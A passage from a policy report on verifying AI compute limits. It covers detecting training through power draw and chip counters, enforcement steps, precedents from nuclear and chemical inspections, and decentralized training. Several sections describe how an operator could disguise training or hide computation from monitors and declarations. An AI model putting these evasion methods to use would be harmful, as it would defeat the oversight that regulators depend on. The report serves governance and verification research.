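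Customers who dislike the checks may go to a provider that doesn't make them. Providers could also move ownership of their foreign data centres out of reach of US law, or buy Chinese chips instead of American ones. Buying Chinese chips is difficult for now because China has a severe shortage of AI chips to export, but this may change. If enough countries adopted a location requirement, customers would find it harder to avoid the checks, because they would face the same ones at other designated sites. If only the United States adopted it, the customers with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to rent chips in other countries.

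## Seeing what the chips are used for

A customer who passes every identity check can still train a model that breaks the rules. A data centre operator has several ways to monitor what its chips are doing without reading the customer's data. These methods measure the amount of computing well and recognise training fairly well, but they reveal almost nothing about what a model is for.

### What the operator can see

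To see what chips are used for, cloud providers can start with their billing records and the traffic passing through each cluster. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on providers' role as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, also looks at whether they could classify customers' work and account for the computing used.

The chips themselves supply more detail. Nvidia's have nine built-in counters, which show how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the rest of the server. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that reading them once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip and reveals no code, data or parameters. The operator can also put electricity meters on a chip, a rack or a whole building.

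### An upper bound on training

Rental records alone are sometimes enough to show that a customer kept to a ceiling on training compute. Take the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the 2023 US executive order, which applied until January 2025. Suppose a customer rents 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for 100 days:

1. One A100 can perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, so 25,000 can perform 7.8 × 10¹⁸.
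2. There are 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds in 100 days.
3. At full speed throughout, the chips would perform 7.8 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations.
4. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, they would perform 2.7 × 10²⁵.

The third figure, the upper bound, is below the threshold, so the provider can clear this customer without knowing anything about the work. A100s handle 8-bit integers twice as fast, which would raise the bound to 1.3 × 10²⁶. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, don't consider 8-bit integers a viable way to train a frontier model from scratch, so a regulator could reasonably accept the lower figure. Newer chips also have an 8-bit format that suits training, so for those the regulator would have to assume the higher speed.

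A bound above the threshold proves much less. In the same 100 days, 25,000 H100s could perform 4.3 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations, but the customer may have used them only to run a chatbot. To find out, the provider has to tell training from inference.

### The rhythm of training

When thousands of chips train a model together, they all compute and then exchange results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. Chips that answer users' requests have no common rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could pick out the rhythm of training.

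All their data were simulated. They took the pattern of power use for training from a published model, in which the chips compute for 55–80% of each cycle and draw about 30% less power for the rest. They found no equivalent model of inference, so they built their own. In each simulated data centre, one large job of either training or inference had 90% of the power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest.

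The detector divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strong each rhythm is in each frame. It then finds the path through the frames that stays on the strongest rhythm, with a penalty for every change of frequency. If the path's score is higher than 99% of the scores from simulated inference, the detector classifies the workload as training. The method comes from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It can follow a rhythm that drifts, as the rhythm of real training does when a chip overheats or a network link is congested.

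The detector caught every training run when the rhythm drifted moderately and 96% when it drifted a great deal. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm caught 98% with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, an innocent data centre would set off about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into a single test of the whole run, designed to flag no more than one innocent site in a thousand. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

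They also tried eight ways of disguising training, but only one, making the training steps extremely irregular, hid much. Its strongest version hid 73% of five-minute windows, but the whole-run test still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In small experiments on a real chip, training disguised this way needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality. That would be a heavy burden for a developer short of chips, though perhaps not for a government with plenty.

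The method could raise false alarms, because bulk inference jobs and a chip's own power controls can both produce a rhythm like that of training. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth the rhythm away, and operators may install them anyway to protect the grid. The verifier would then need another meter closer to the chips. The method also can't detect training in which the chips don't work in step, or tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one. Its most serious weakness is probably the home-made model of inference, because the false-alarm rates will be wrong if real inference looks different. Nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre.

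### Tests on real chips

Rahman and Tajdari used the built-in counters to record 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine kinds of Nvidia chip, and taught a classifier to recognise training from 30 seconds of readings. It was right 98.2% of the time and did about as well on kinds of chip that were not in its training data. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that wasn't training, so a provider would have to combine many readings before accusing a customer.

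The researchers then disguised training and improved the classifier over five rounds. The classifier was right 92% of the time on average when a disguise was new to it, but it caught only 43% to 87% of training disguised by someone who had studied how it worked. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips. This is encouraging because frontier training needs thousands of chips, but the largest test used only eight.

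Counters are useful only if their readings are genuine. A probe on the power cable avoids relying on the operator's readings because the inspector owns it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters.

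They also made 680 recordings of training disguised by four methods, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The classifier caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the methods, though it had not been trained on them. For the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, which rose to at least 98% once they added a rule specifically for detecting the dip.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a check that inspectors could use even if they trusted neither the chip nor the server. They would give the chip test calculations and measure how fast it completes them and whether the data are in its own memory. A chip secretly doing other work should have less speed and memory to spare for the tests.

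### Comparing the work with a declaration

If operators must declare what they run, inspectors can record what the declared work looks like and investigate anything that differs, without having to recognise every kind of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 with a small language model. The monitor was trained only on recordings of inference and idling, but it flagged at least 99.9% of training, disguised or not. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors at a large site would have to look for patterns across many chips.

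The weak point is the original recording. If an operator secretly trains while inspectors are making it, the monitor learns to accept training. In one of Kimpson's tests, training made up only 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, yet the monitor completely missed the best-hidden run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with training runs of their own.

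The same study also tested published classifiers by Gargiulo and Kulp, which were made elsewhere, on the new recordings. One labelled all of the permitted processing of users' prompts as training. Another made few such mistakes but missed the best-hidden run. A figure like 97% may therefore not hold at a site where the chips run different models.

Power draw is a poor guide to how much computing took place. On an A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers involved, while a hidden 8-bit operation could cost as little as 0.51. If declared work uses less energy than inspectors have to allow for, the operator can spend the difference on something else. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

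hidden operations ≤ the smaller of (spare energy ÷ energy per hidden operation) and (free time × speed of hidden work)

In the worst case that Kimpson and colleagues calculated, declared work takes up 42% of the machine's 16-bit capacity. The spare energy could power hidden work equal to 116% of that capacity, and the remaining 58% of the time, at double speed, allows the same amount. A meter alone therefore can't rule out more hidden operations than the machine's entire normal output. In trials, Kimpson and colleagues hid 41%.

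The worst case falls to 34% if inspectors re-run the declared work on their own chips to measure how much energy it needs. This also requires knowing the operator's clock speed, which no outside sensor can yet read reliably. With several more favourable assumptions, the worst case falls to 5.9%. At a site with a million H100s, that would still be equivalent to 59,000 chips, enough to pass 10²⁶ operations in a month.

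### Stronger checks

Inspectors can also re-run work to check that the operator did what it declared. The developer saves copies of the model during training, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen segments with the declared code and data to see whether they get roughly the same result. As with counting chips, a random sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsified 1% of the segments. If a run of 10²⁶ operations has 10,000 segments, repeating 300 would take about 1,500 H100s a month. Baker and colleagues caution that a developer might fake results that pass such a test, and nobody has a complete defence against this.

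The chips could also keep signed logs. An AI chip could issue a certificate, signed with a secret key, stating which code and data produced a model. A limited version already exists as open-source software. Stopping an operator from deleting a certificate or never making one is much harder and would require chips that cannot run without the logging software.

Confidential computing lets inspectors test a model without seeing it. Both sides approve a program in advance, the chip runs it on encrypted data, and only the result comes out. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Chip makers including Nvidia already sell versions of the technology, but it may not withstand attacks by a determined state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions and related security features.

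Inspectors who stayed at a site could guard the meters, supervise the recordings and bring in trusted equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp say that probes like theirs would probably need continuous on-site monitoring. A location requirement helps most here, because it limits the number of sites that need resident inspectors.

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, group the possible checks into six layers. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and physical sensors combined with re-running computations. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to cover every route to a violation, so that if one misses a violation, another can catch it. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, their combined chance would be 87.5%. The real figure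 would probably be lower, because an operator who controls the building and the staff may be able to weaken several layers at once.

| Check | What it can show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rental records | Upper bound on computing | In use |
| Chip counters | Training or inference, if readings are genuine | Counters in use; classifiers experimental |
| Meter on the building | Rhythm of large training runs | Simulated only |
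| Probe on each chip | Training, or work that doesn't match the declaration | Tested on single chips |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fit the declaration | Best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work took place | Methods published; faking unsolved |
| Signed logs | How a model was made | Limited version exists |
| Confidential computing | Results of tests on a hidden model | On sale and piloted; security doubtful |
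| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Usable now; reliability unclear |

Only the simplest checks are ready now. Baker and colleagues think the personnel layers could start with little preparation, but that the technical layers could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. The personnel layers, however, depend on violations needing many people, and AI is doing more of the work of developing AI.

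### Which rules the checks can support

| Usage rule | What the enforcer has to establish | Prospects at a known site |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training compute | Amount of computing, and whether it was training | Good if the ceiling is high |
| Inference only | That no training took place | Fair; weaker against a skilled operator |
| Safety tests before release | Which model the developer tested and released | Possible with signed logs or re-running |
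| Ban on certain customers | Who benefits from the work | Little help from these checks |
| Ban on certain purposes | What the data and model are for | Poor |

A ceiling on training compute is the easiest rule to check because rental records already show which customers rent too little compute to break it. The provider needs to look more closely only at the few who remain. A low ceiling is much harder to check, since a violation could fall within the sensors' margin of error. For this reason, Baker and colleagues limit their framework to uses of thousands of chips for months.

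Reinforcement learning complicates even this rule. The model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the developer updates the model to make good answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference, so the chips may spend most of their time on work that looks permitted. This resembles the disguises that were hardest to detect, although the developer may not be trying to hide anything. Gargiulo and Kulp tested three kinds of training, but not reinforcement learning. The rule also has to say which operations count. If 80% of a run of 10²⁶ operations goes on producing answers, a regulator who counted only the updates would record 2 × 10²⁵. Counting everything that contributes to the new model would be safer, but the provider would then have to know which inference was part of training.

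To enforce a rule that requires safety tests before release, inspectors have to know that the developer tested the same model it released. Signed logs could establish this, and confidential computing could let officials run the tests themselves. Officials would still have to decide which tests measure the danger, and existing tests are limited.

To enforce a ban on using chips for a particular purpose, someone has to examine the data or the model, for example by searching training data for forbidden biological sequences. That could work if the developer declares the data honestly, but it is much less useful against someone running a harmful model on a few chips, because the harm may depend on what a user does with the model's answers.

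### When the operator is also the developer

A customer that rents chips controls the software it runs on them but not the underlying system, so the provider can read the counters without trusting the customer. A company that runs its own chips, such as Google, controls both. No other company has rental records to compare with what it reports, and it could in principle alter the counter readings before a regulator saw them.

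Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that their method would need three protections against a dishonest owner: counters that nobody can tamper with, signed readings, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. Their tests did not provide these. All the experiments on real chips described above used Nvidia hardware. Google relies mainly on its own TPUs, so someone would have to repeat the tests on those.

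Until then, a regulator could treat owner-operators more strictly than cloud customers. It could install its own meters at the owner-operators' sites, station inspectors there, re-run declared work and give staff protected channels for reporting violations. It could also compare each company's declared training with the chips on its register, since the upper bound applies whoever owns the chips. But the bound is least useful for the largest owners, whose fleets could exceed almost any ceiling many times over even if they only ran inference.

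### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers may object that monitoring exposes their work. Rahman and Tajdari reply that the counters show only physical effects such as heat and power. That is a good answer for readings taken once a second but less convincing for fast probes. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals to recover the structure and even the parameters of AI models, and have reconstructed users' text from signs of which parts of a model were active.

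Inspectors can reduce this risk by collecting less data. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked nearly as well with 1/256 of the readings, and the meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose for whole buildings needs only two readings a second. A regulator could forbid faster recording and delete the readings once it had classified the work.

Re-running work and testing models raise a bigger problem, because inspectors need the code, data and parameters, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this in a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspectors would control the machines, and the developer would control what left the building, perhaps only a "pass" or "fail". Both sides would also examine the designs of any sensors and physically limit what the sensors could transmit. This might satisfy a company dealing with its own government. Rival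 states would have more reason to worry about espionage, and they would first have to build the centres and agree on equipment that both trusted.

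## Stopping a forbidden use, and what earlier inspection regimes achieved

An enforcer who finds a forbidden training run has to stop it before it ends, because a developer with a finished model can copy its parameters elsewhere. For a frontier model, that leaves the enforcer a few weeks or months. How quickly anyone could act depends on who operates the chips and which government controls the site.

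### A customer of a US cloud provider

Suppose Congress capped training at 10²⁶ operations (no federal law does so today) and a company rented 50,000 H100s in the United States to exceed the cap. At 40% of peak speed, it would reach the cap in 29 days. The table shows a possible response, with rough guesses for the times of the inquiry, suspension, seizure and penalty.

| Step | Who has the power | Time |
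|---|---|---|
| Report | Provider | 9 to 23 days into the run |
| Inquiry | Regulator | Days to weeks |
| Suspension | Provider, by choice or under an order | Hours |
| Seizure of stored models and data | Police or regulator, usually with a warrant | Days |
| Appeal | Judge or senior official | Three weeks, if it follows export rules |
| Penalty | Regulator or court | Months to years |

The time left for the inquiry depends on how the provider estimates the customer's computing use. Suppose it reports customers who reach 80% of the cap, the level of Heim and Egan's second warning. If it assumes that chips run at peak speed, it reports this customer after nine days, and the regulator has almost three weeks before the customer actually reaches the cap. If it assumes 40% of peak speed, it reports the customer after 23 days, and the regulator has less than six days.

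The provider can suspend an account within hours. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares this role to that of airlines, which check passengers' identities and turn some of them away. The provider would also have to block downloads, because developers save copies of a model throughout training and the customer could finish training the latest one elsewhere. The saved copies make a mistaken suspension less harmful, because the customer can resume training from the last copy. But somebody would have to pay for the idle chips, and 50,000 of them cost $6 million a day at about $5 per chip-hour, the price implied by Heim and Egan's 2023 estimate.

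US export law has an emergency order that a regime for AI chips could copy. The eCFR's *§ 766.24 Temporary denials* lets an assistant secretary of commerce suspend a company's export privileges for up to 180 days without a hearing if BIS shows that a violation is imminent. Showing that a violation is likely is enough, even if BIS doesn't know when it would happen. The company can appeal, but the order stays in force during the appeal. A judge has 10 working days to recommend a decision, and the under secretary who runs BIS then has five to make it.

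Three weeks is quick for an appeal, but it would leave about $126 million worth of computing idle in this example. The head of the agency that asked for the order also makes the final decision. It would be fairer for someone outside the agency to decide.

Penalties come too late to stop a run, though they may discourage the next one. A wilful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with using a front company in Thailand to obtain controlled chips for China. But a May 2026 audit by the Commerce Department OIG (2026), the department's internal watchdog, found weaknesses in how BIS chose which shipments to Russia and Belarus to check, recorded the results and completed enforcement actions.

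### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The US government has already cut off access to AI models at very short notice. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic announced the same day that it had disabled both models for all customers, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports. Commerce ended the order on 30 June.

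Legal commentators cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, called this the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Commerce acted by private letter, without consulting other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that the law did not require interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

The order applied only to foreigners, but Americans lost access too. Its legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and that users never see the model's parameters or code when they send a prompt. A company sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce dropped the order. A law with a clear threshold and a published procedure would be easier to defend in court.

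The episode is good evidence that a well-known American company will switch off a service within hours if the government tells it to. It is weaker evidence about companies that train models in secret, because everyone knew who ran Fable and Mythos, and officials didn't have to find or inspect any chips.

### A developer that runs its own chips

If Google broke a cap on training in its own data centre, no separate provider could report it or suspend its access. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that AI companies shouldn't escape the duties of compute providers by calling their use internal, but even with those duties, they would be reporting on themselves.

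Regulators could depend less on the company if it needed approval before starting a run. Under MIRI's draft treaty, any run above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty's technical body could also pause a run if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities.

If the company ignored an order to stop, officials could cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international agreements. They consider complete shutdown a reliable last resort, because an operator can turn off every chip in a data centre from a single point.

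They deliberately leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which would be large here. The same building might run email, search and hospital software, so a regulator would hesitate to turn everything off over one training run, and the company would know that. Separate power and network switches for each cluster would make the threat of a shutdown more credible.

The table compares the two domestic cases with two abroad.

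| Case | Who could stop the work soonest | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of a US cloud provider | Provider | A late report |
| US owner-operator | The developer itself, or officials at the site | No independent provider |
| US-owned site abroad | The American parent company, remotely | Host government may object or take over |
| Foreign-owned site with US chips | Foreign operator or host government | US officials can't enter without permission |

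### Sites in other countries

The US can order an American company to stop work at a data centre in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, and the company can usually comply remotely. But the company also has to obey local law. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations. A company could therefore receive an American order to shut down a cluster and a local order to keep it running.

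If the host government seized the building, the company could lock its accounts and withdraw its engineers, but the chips would still work for anyone with the skill to set them up again. Brookings warns that even without a seizure, host countries could gain influence over American decisions because large data centres are so costly to relocate.

US officials need the host government's permission even to inspect a foreign-owned site. In 2022 BIS adopted a policy for host governments that don't cooperate, described in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31 Including YMTC to Unverified List* (2022). If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS puts the company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder to ship goods to the company. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, which brings much stricter controls. In those 120 days, a cluster like ByteDance's in Malaysia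 could complete six training runs of 10²⁶ operations, one after another.

BIS also has few people for this work. The Commerce Department OIG (2026) found in a June audit that BIS officers check less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong. BIS had 247 enforcement positions in 2025 and asked Congress for money to hire 18 more officers to monitor compliance abroad, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025).

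When a host refuses to cooperate, most of the remaining leverage works slowly. BIS can refuse licences for new chips. If the world's computing power keeps doubling every nine months, a site that gets no new chips will have half its original share after nine months. Withholding spare parts takes longer to have an effect. If 5% of the chips failed each year and the operator couldn't replace them, a site with 36,000 chips would still have about 31,000 working after three years.

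Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule also covers software and technology related to the chips. BIS could therefore hold back updates, but the installed software would keep working. None of these measures would stop a run that had already begun.

The US has more leverage before it ships the chips. It could require the host government to grant inspection rights in writing as a condition of supply. Taiwan offers a nuclear precedent. It isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the IAEA inspect its facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a similar bargain in the treaty itself, which gives countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology if they accept inspections.

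### What earlier inspectors caught and missed

Nuclear safeguards, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons all required states to declare sites and open them to inspectors.

| Regime | Declared sites | What inspectors could do | What it achieved | What it missed or left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Over 700 | Measure material, install cameras and seals, take samples | Exposed false declarations by North Korea | Iraq's secret programme before 1991 |
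| Chemical Weapons Convention | 97 production facilities | Inspect them and verify their destruction | Destruction of most of them | Weapons that Syria kept or made after joining |
| START I | About 70 in the former Soviet Union | Count missiles and check the warheads on them | Cuts of more than 4,000 warheads on each side | Warheads in storage, which it didn't limit |

Iraq is the most worrying precedent for designated sites. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, but Iraq did some of its weapons work in undeclared buildings at the same site. Inspectors uncovered the secret programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. An AI developer could admit inspectors to one hall of a data centre and run a forbidden job in the next, so inspectors would need access to the whole site.

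In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared material as well as check what a state has declared. According to Scher and colleagues, 144 states had accepted such visits by June 2025. But the protocol is voluntary, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, points out that the most worrying states can refuse it.

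*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA's system "credible, timely, and independent", and credits it with detecting violations by North Korea in the 1990s and Iran in the early 2000s. This is a little generous, since Scher and colleagues note that intelligence from member states helped in both cases. Detection also did not stop North Korea, which refused a special inspection, later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

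A right to inspect achieves little if governments are unwilling to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state. Baker and colleagues report that none has ever taken place. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but international investigators held its government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017.

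MIRI's draft treaty also has challenge inspections, but they would be easier to block than those under the chemical convention. Every member of an executive council would have to agree to each inspection, and the council would at first consist only of the US and China, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it.

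The draft would give the host 24 hours to admit inspectors and allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Nobody could easily remove thousands of chips in that time, especially as officials could search vehicles leaving the site. But an operator would have plenty of time to stop a job and delete the records.

START I had the best record of the three, but it also had the easiest task. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, which satellites could watch between inspections. The two sides exchanged the coordinates of their weapons and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. The treaty also banned intercontinental missiles from space-launch sites, where inspectors might have confused them with civilian rockets. MIRI's draft similarly discourages governments from mixing AI chips with other computers in designated data centres.

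Even successful inspections last only as long as both sides want them. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh or X-ray vehicles leaving them. After these inspections ended, Russia developed a missile that the US said broke the treaty, and the US withdrew in 2019. Inspections under New START, which replaced START I, stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed.

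### How far the comparison holds

Ansari cites a study by Vermeer that compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found none to be a perfect model. Designated sites for AI chips have quite a lot in common with nuclear safeguards, since inspectors can count chips much as they measure uranium, but the two differ more in what happens after the count.

Private ownership is probably the smallest difference. Chemical companies are private too, and Congress passed a law in 1998 requiring American ones to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. But companies can also stop an agreement from reaching that stage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. That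 convention still has no formal verification, and Baker and colleagues say it has been notoriously violated. AI developers have at least as much to lose from a leak, because a competitor could use stolen model parameters immediately.

Civilian use makes AI chips much harder to control than chemical weapons. Inspectors could oversee the destruction of nerve-agent factories because no law-abiding business needed them, but most AI chips have to keep running. Nuclear inspectors also have to allow civilian use, but they can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring it, and can find traces of enriched uranium long after somebody has moved the rest. An AI chip is the same whether its owner is training a forbidden model or recommending videos, and a computation leaves no trace on it once the operator has deleted the logs.

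AI chips become obsolete quickly, so losing a few matters less than losing a few kilograms of plutonium, which stays dangerous for thousands of years. A missing H100 makes up a shrinking share of the world's computing power, although better algorithms partly compensate for its age. But rapid change also leaves little time to build an inspection regime. The IAEA took 13 years after its founding to settle on a standard inspection agreement, and AI chips would go through several generations in that time.

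The hardest difference to deal with is that people can copy a trained model. A government can prevent a bomb by seizing stolen plutonium, but if it seizes chips after training, copies of the model may already be on servers in other countries. Chip inspectors therefore have to work faster than nuclear inspectors. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month, but 1,000 H100s could finish a training run banned by MIRI's draft treaty in 12 days.

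One response is to ban only activities that inspectors can detect in time. Governments did this in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect. For AI, the equivalent would be a high limit on training compute.

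## Computing that remains outside the designated sites

A high limit on training compute allows for some chips that never reach a designated site. These would come from small clusters that the rule exempts, smuggling, countries that refuse to take part, and consumer hardware such as gaming cards.

MIRI's draft treaty exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. Even 1% of the world's chips would be more than enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in a month, but only if someone could make the scattered chips work together.

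### Countries that don't take part

Officials can track new chips from the factory only if the country that makes them cooperates. TSMC makes 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and some of the remaining 10% or so come from countries that would probably take part. The main uncertainty is China, which has its own AI chip industry. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, but it included only Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips, so Huawei's would add to that total.

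A location requirement that China rejected would not prevent frontier training there, because its existing stock of chips appears to be large enough. China had 15% of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and one projection puts its share of AI data-centre capacity at about 5% in 2030. Applied to today's global stock, those shares imply between 2.2 and 6.6 million H100-equivalents, including imported chips. Even 2.2 million would be enough for 10²⁶ operations in under a day and 10²⁸ in a little over two months. Export controls might slow the growth of China's stock.

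Future production could make this worse. If the world's stock doubled again in nine months and 1% of the new chips came from factories outside the scheme, those factories would have added 440,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine times what a developer needs to perform 10²⁶ operations in a month.

Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few states that refused to comply, but not if those states had already acquired large numbers of untracked chips. States that expected a ban might also stockpile chips. Barnett therefore recommends exporting chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept verification. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, which gives governments some time, but Ansari warns that manufacturing may stay concentrated for only about as long as engineers need to develop and deploy the more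 ambitious controls built into chips.

### Training over the internet

Chips training a model together normally exchange results about once a second, so developers put them in one building. Over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second, each exchange for a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days. Epoch AI calculates that the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

Researchers get round this by exchanging results less often. In the most common method, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then combine compressed versions of their changes. This wastes some computing. Going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as losing a third of the computing power, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that training across 10,000 sites would take six times as many operations.

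Large companies may use similar methods to link their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from projects in which many independent contributors pool their chips. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build larger single sites first. Inspectors could oversee such a run more easily than one on pooled chips, because each site would be big enough to designate and they could add up the computing done at all of them.

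The table shows some of the largest training runs conducted over the internet. The last column uses a standard approximation that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data.

| Run | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
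| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest run of this kind. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and an automated system scored and rewarded each contribution. The model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary data centre in 2023. It scored 67% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with Llama's 66%, but did worse on some tests of common sense.

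Covenant-72B is weaker evidence about exempt hardware than its openness suggests. Each participant was expected to bring at least eight B200 chips, which together equal about 18 H100s. Under MIRI's draft treaty, every participant would have had to use a monitored facility.

Pluralis-8B was trained on hardware that most location requirements would not cover. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training ran for 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run, yet the system was 63% as efficient as a data centre with H100s. The engineering is impressive, but the amount of computing was tiny. About 20 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit speed could have done the same work in the same time, and at that pace 10²⁶ operations would take more than 400 years.

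In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing behind frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up with the frontier around mid-2031. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much computing as Consilience, so it doesn't suggest that internet training is keeping up this pace.

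Recruiting enough computers is probably a bigger obstacle than connecting them. The largest precedent is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, whose computers at their peak could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth around $30 billion, enough to pay for a data centre capable of a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that networks that train models over the internet could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

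Internet training is therefore not yet much of a threat to a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations. It is more of a threat to MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴, because Covenant-72B used almost half that many. Public projects have to advertise for contributors, so a government would know about them and could prosecute organisers on its own territory. Someone training in secret would have to do without volunteers. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds through modelling that training across small sites is possible at extra cost.

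### Looking for small clusters on the power grid

Satellites can't find a cluster of 16 chips, but its electricity use may give it away. Parshall estimates the load as follows:

1. A server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip.
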